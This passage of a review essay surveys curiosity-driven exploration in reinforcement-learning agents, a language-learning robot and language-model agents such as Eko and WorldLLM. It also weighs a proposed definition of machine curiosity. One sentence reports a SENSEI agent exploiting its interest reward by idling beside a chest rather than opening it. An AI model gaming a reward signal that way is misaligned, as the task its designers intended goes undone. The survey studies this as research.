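The study also trained agents for a million steps each, with 13 runs per reward. Agents with an entropy reward, APT, did worse on almost every measure of progress than agents with NovelD. NovelD rewards crossing from familiar to unfamiliar states and uses RND to tell them apart. This ranking agrees with Keller and colleagues' few-shot averages, in which RND did well and an APT variant did not. The NovelD agents roughly matched the children but covered less of the map. Adults did better than the children and the NovelD agents,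 but unlike the agents, they had prior knowledge to draw on.

The APT agents had lower entropy than the other trained agents, although they were trained to maximize it. Lidayan and colleagues measured entropy over their simplified states, while the agents' reward depended on everything in view. An agent could therefore earn rewards for trivial differences, such as trees in slightly different places, much as it could by watching a noisy television.

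They trained no agent on empowerment because calculating it took too much compute. They found that entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising, and they propose rewarding entropy early and empowerment later. No experiment here has tested that schedule. Empowerment rewards gave weak results in DreamerV3, so a quantity that rises as people make progress may still be a poor reward to train on.

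### A robot that learns commands

In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026) trained a simulated robot to connect words with actions, with and without curiosity. The robot has two wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. It receives commands such as "push left red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 commands, of which the robot practised 60. The researchers used the other 120 to test whether it could act on new combinations of familiar words.

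The robot earns a reward for carrying out the command, a bonus for varied movements, and a curiosity reward for each sense:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\,q(z_t \mid o_t, a_{t-1}, h_{t-1}) \,\big\|\, p(z_t \mid a_{t-1}, h_{t-1})\,\big).$$

Here $z_t$ is the robot's internal estimate of its situation, $o_t$ is the new observation, $h_{t-1}$ is the robot's memory and $\eta$ sets the weight. The reward is large when an observation changes that estimate a lot. It resembles information gain, but it measures change in the robot's belief about its present situation rather than about the rules of the environment. The robot's world model is trained to minimize the same quantity.

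A feedback voice also names any goal the robot achieves, even the wrong one, much like the simulated partner in SAC-GLAM. A robot that does not follow a command can therefore still learn what its action is called. With full curiosity, the robot also receives a reward when the voice names something unexpected.

Each condition had ten robots. One epoch consists of an episode of at most 30 steps and a round of training.

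| Condition | Epochs | Success on new commands |
|---|---|---|
| Full curiosity | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| No curiosity | 60,000 | 41% |
| No curiosity | 120,000 | 80.8% |

Robots with curiosity about sight, touch and movement, but not about the voice, fell between the first two. Curiosity roughly halved the practice needed, but Tinker and colleagues conclude that it is "not strictly necessary" for learning to generalise. In *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a statement from their institute, OIST, Tinker says the robots appear to reach a genuine understanding of language in half the time. The halving matches the figures, but the robots understand only combinations of 17 words and phrases.

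The variety of commands mattered at least as much as curiosity. When the vocabulary allowed only 48 commands and the robots again practised a third of them, success on new commands fell to 29%, even with full curiosity.

In one demonstration, a fully trained curious robot saw the scene only once, then relied on its own predictions to touch the top of a yellow pillar. Halfway through training, the same robot had wandered off and predicted an object that did not exist, so its predictions improved with experience. Tinker and colleagues did not give this test to robots without curiosity, so it doesn't show what curiosity contributed.

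### What carries over to language models

The agents and robots in these experiments began with almost no knowledge. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), the robot received each word as a position in a list of 18, so at first "red" had no more in common with "blue" than with "push left". Such a learner can learn from almost any wider exploration. A language model already knows that trees yield wood, and many of its remaining errors are confident ones, like the plan to mine iron nuggets. Surprise could direct it to these errors even in places it has often visited, where a novelty reward would have faded. The two kinds of reward could therefore rank differently for language models.

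Actions are also simpler in Crafter and the robot task than at a computer terminal. Crafter players choose from a short list, and the robot sets four motor values, so random variation soon produces every basic move. An agent at a terminal can write any command, and an intrinsic reward can reinforce an unusual command only after the agent has tried it.

The difficulty of comparing states may carry over most directly to language agents, because web pages and terminal output vary in even more ways that are irrelevant than the view in Crafter does. Which differences an agent ignores may affect its exploration as much as whether it uses curiosity or entropy.

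## Which of these systems are curious, and what they have in common

Researchers have used "curiosity" to mean a penalty for seeing the same text twice, a bonus for improbable wording, a search for badly predicted events and a willingness to open an unexpected file. Amayuelas and colleagues want to apply the term to fewer of these. They argue that current language-model agents explore stochastically, meaning the agents vary what they sample from a fixed model without improving any prediction about the world they act in.

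One example is an agent investigating a new material. A stochastic explorer generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its prompt. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts for the possible experiments, runs the most informative one, and uses the result to choose the next.

### Five requirements and four tests

The requirements come from older research on artificial curiosity, where agents usually started with no knowledge. A language model already knows a great deal, so Amayuelas and colleagues added conditions that separate what it learns in an environment from what it knew before. They propose a behavioural test for each of the first four requirements.

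| Requirement | What the system must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the environment will respond to its actions, not what the model itself will write | The agent predicts an outcome before acting, and the tester compares this with what happens |
| Update from interaction | Improve its predictions during the episode because of what it observes | Error on unseen responses falls after a controlled set of observations, and falls more than for a copy that did not receive them |
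| Act to learn | Choose actions by where its predictions should improve | Among actions of similar value for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, but not after the tester removes the intrinsic signal |
| Retain the improvement | Keep the improvement once the observations have left the context window, the limited text a model can read at once | Accuracy survives a reset that keeps the agent's stored state, but not a reset that wipes it too |
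| Choose what to investigate | Set its own questions | None |

A system that meets the first four criteria has the kind of curiosity that Amayuelas and colleagues call task-driven. The fifth criterion applies only to open-ended curiosity, where nobody tells the agent what to study.

The controls matter because language models already know things from their training text. If a model still predicts that seeds need water after the tester has wiped everything it stored, it probably learned that from the text. The tests are meant for systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Until someone runs them on such a system, Amayuelas and colleagues would call its curiosity undemonstrated rather than absent. When a system's parts are visible, they judge whether it is curious from its design.

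### Seven systems compared

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes Eko, a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 that controlled a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Unlike most of the systems discussed so far, Eko had no reward, and it was given no task for 30 hours. The island and Eko's context were reset every hour, and only its text files remained. The model's weights never changed.

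Thirteen such agents climbed hills, stacked blocks, invented sports and ran experiments. Cloos and colleagues then gave them four one-hour tasks and compared them with thirteen newcomers. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, against 3.5 for the newcomers, but had no clear advantage at building the tallest tower.

The next table applies the five requirements to Eko and six earlier systems. The verdicts on WorldLLM come from Amayuelas and colleagues. They did not rate the other six systems, so those rows are an interpretation of their criteria. A dash means the system has no prediction of the environment to update or retain.

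| System | Predicts | Updates | Acts to learn | Retains | Chooses questions | What changes | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldLLM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Hypotheses in the prompt | Prediction |
| GLAM | No | – | No | – | No | Weights | Task success |
| MAGELLAN | Partly | In training | Partly | Yes | Partly | Weights | Task success and estimates of it |
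| RWML | Yes | In training | No | Yes | No | Weights | Prediction and task success |
| Penalty for repeated observations | No | – | No | – | No | Weights | Task success and repetition |
| Paprika | No | – | Unclear | – | No | Weights | Task success |
| Eko | At times | Likely | At times | Likely | Mostly | Memory files | Activities and task scores |

GLAM and the agent penalised for repetition both have a value head that predicts reward, but neither acts to improve that prediction. Dupty and colleagues describe their repetition penalty in terms of information gain. However, they measure information as the logarithm of the number of distinct observations, so every new line of text counts, even if it doesn't help the agent predict anything.

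Paprika's model asks informative questions, which looks like acting to learn. The proposed test could not easily confirm this in the game of twenty questions, because the test compares actions that are about equally useful for the task, and a more informative question is usually also more useful.

RWML learns to predict, but attempts at tasks determine which experience it learns from. MAGELLAN uses learning progress to choose goals from a set that Gaven and colleagues supplied, but it predicts only its success at those goals. Nobody has combined the two methods, although MAGELLAN's way of choosing goals could supply RWML with transitions.

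Eko has no separate predictor, but its agents sometimes made predictions and tested them. One noticed that a block thrown mid-jump flew unusually far. It proposed that thrown objects inherit the thrower's velocity, expected that a throw made while falling would not go as far, and confirmed the prediction. The island's designers had not known that their simulator allowed the technique.

Cloos and colleagues also ran something close to the retention test. One agent had written down that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. When they erased every mention of this from its files, the number of five-block towers it built in an hour fell from six to two on average, and its scores on the other tasks did not change. This shows that the skill depended on the notes, but the researchers counted towers rather than testing predictions.

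It is less clear why Eko explored, because a file in its workspace described it as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents without that file and with a shorter prompt, and counted the different activities they did. Testing whether those agents acted to learn would instead require checking whether they still preferred informative actions.

All seven systems retain something from experience, but only the WorldLLM and RWML studies measured how well a model predicted the result of an action. This test would be easy to add to the others. For example, a researcher could ask a trained GLAM agent what it will see after turning left.

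### Two systems near the definition

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) is one of two other systems Amayuelas and colleagues discuss that come close to their definition. It trained agents in MiniHack, a dungeon game, and with a simulated robot arm at a desk. GPT-4 first compared pairs of images and picked the more interesting one, and a network learned to reproduce these preferences as a reward. The agent trained a world model and earned this reward, plus another for actions whose results several predictors disagreed about. Without the disagreement reward, an agent in one game carried a key to a locked chest and then stayed there, because standing by the chest scored as interesting and opening it would have ended the episode. With both rewards, the agent solved the games more often while exploring, and its world model later helped it learn them faster than agents that started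 from scratch. The world model's weights keep what the agent learns, but GPT-4 doesn't change. GPT-4's judgments of what is interesting are also fixed before exploration begins, so the agent does not fully choose what to investigate.

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches scientific datasets for surprising findings. GPT-4o judges repeatedly whether a hypothesis is true, both before and after it sees the result of an experiment on the data. If it answers "true" eight times out of ten before and once out of ten after, its estimated belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45. Because the belief has crossed 0.5, the finding counts as a surprise, and the system becomes more likely to explore related hypotheses. Across 21 datasets, with 500 experiments each, this search found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods. People with advanced scientific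 or technical degrees also found 67% of its surprises surprising, compared with 11–21% of findings chosen by asking the model directly whether they were surprising, interesting or useful. The results stay in the search record, and the model's weights don't change. Of the systems here, AutoDiscovery comes closest to choosing its own questions, but people still supply the datasets.

### Does learning within the context window count?

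One objection to the definition is that a language model already learns from interaction without changing its weights, because its predictions often improve as observations accumulate in its prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the requirements to predict and to update, but reply that it doesn't make the agent choose informative actions and that the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context window.

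Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested whether such learning can at least guide exploration. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict outcomes in many versions of a game from records of random play. Then they froze it and trained a separate policy to gather useful observations. The policy's reward for an observation $s_t$ is

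$$r_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \big[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t' \setminus t})\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the frozen predictor, $h_{t'}$ is the history before step $t'$, and $h_{t' \setminus t}$ is the same history with $s_t$ hidden. An observation earns a reward if seeing it helps the predictor with what comes later.

In one experiment, the policy chose where to measure an unknown function on a checkerboard whose tiles differed in noise. A policy rewarded for prediction error sought the noisy tiles and learned less than it would have by measuring at random. A policy rewarded with $r^{\text{sum}}$ did as well as one trained directly on the final test score. Prediction error showed the same weakness in noisy versions of Mastermind and of Alchemy, a game about how potions change stones, but it did well in both games without the noise.

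In these games, an action's result depends on the hidden rules but not on the current state. In Mastermind, for example, a guess doesn't change the code. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for such games the average of $r^{\text{sum}}$ approaches the true information gain as episodes get longer. They also prove that when outcomes are partly random and also depend on the current state, no reward computed from a finite number of the predictor's probabilities always equals the information gain on average.

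For example, a token might move one square left or right at every step, depending on a fair coin toss. An agent that knows this rule has nothing left to learn about how it moves, but seeing the token's current position still reduces the agent's uncertainty about the next position from 1.5 bits to 1 bit. The average $r^{\text{sum}}$ reward for each look is therefore half a bit, so the agent could keep watching the token much as it would a noisy television.

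Deterministic environments, such as WorldLLM's game, escape this negative result, because an ideal predictor's average error there equals the information gain.

Amayuelas and colleagues somewhat overstate this work's result when they cite it as showing that the approach works only when actions don't change the environment. The proof shows that the reward is biased when they do, not that it is useless, and the experiments included no game in which actions change the state. Those experiments also used small transformers trained for each game. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large general models are often poorly calibrated, which would distort the reward. The method also doesn't retain what it learns after the episode, so it doesn't address half of the reply to the objection.

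### Are tool use and reinforcement learning enough?

Another objection is that coding and web agents already interact with an environment, since they run commands, read the output and adjust. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction is necessary but not sufficient, because such an agent doesn't measurably improve a prediction from what it observes. As evidence, they cite Engländer and colleagues' finding that agents often ignore a planted solution they have seen.

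That evidence is about how agents act, not how well they predict. An agent that ignores a file called solution.sh may still predict the next folder listing better because it saw the file. To support the reply, someone would have to run the update test on a tool-using agent by comparing its predictions with those of a copy that had not seen the output.

Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty because it changes the model's weights through experience. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that these changes usually come between training episodes, too late to affect what the agent investigates in the current one. But they count WorldLLM as curious even though it revises its hypotheses only after each batch of transitions, so a strict reading of "during the episode" might exclude it too.

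A better reason to resist the objection is that updating a model's weights through interaction doesn't guarantee better predictions. In the terminal experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues, training on tasks alone barely improved prediction.

### Does the definition matter?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that reserving the word "curious" takes little effort, since researchers need only state which requirements a system meets. That would help readers tell whether a "curious" model learned anything about its world, because both a bonus for improbable wording and WorldLLM's search for badly predicted events are called curiosity.

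However, the definition doesn't reliably identify useful systems. The penalty for repeated observations does not meet it, but still helped an agent complete more household tasks. The definition could even exclude good ways of building a world model. Never Give Up, the novelty reward that did well in the comparison by Keller and colleagues, does not meet it either, because it does not favour actions by how much they are expected to improve the agent's predictions.

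Other definitions would also change which systems count as curious. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) lists among its properties taking a fairly direct route to whatever would satisfy curiosity, and not returning once it is satisfied. Dupty and colleagues' penalty discourages such returns, but WorldLLM's explorer can keep earning rewards for events that its hypotheses never predict well. Engländer and colleagues define curiosity by behaviour, so an agent with fixed weights and no memory could qualify.

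An agent can also meet the requirements and still learn false rules. One of the WorldLLM lists that Levy and colleagues published included the false rule about watering animals. The update test might not catch such a rule, because average error can fall even when some of the rules behind the predictions are wrong.

Retaining what was learned can make this worse. One Eko agent had recorded that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. After Cloos and colleagues erased this false belief, the agent built taller towers. Another agent had recorded that the rock could not be placed, but later tried again at a greater height and succeeded. A reward for prediction error would not necessarily prompt such a retest, because an agent that trusts its note may never try to place the rock and so never see its prediction fail.
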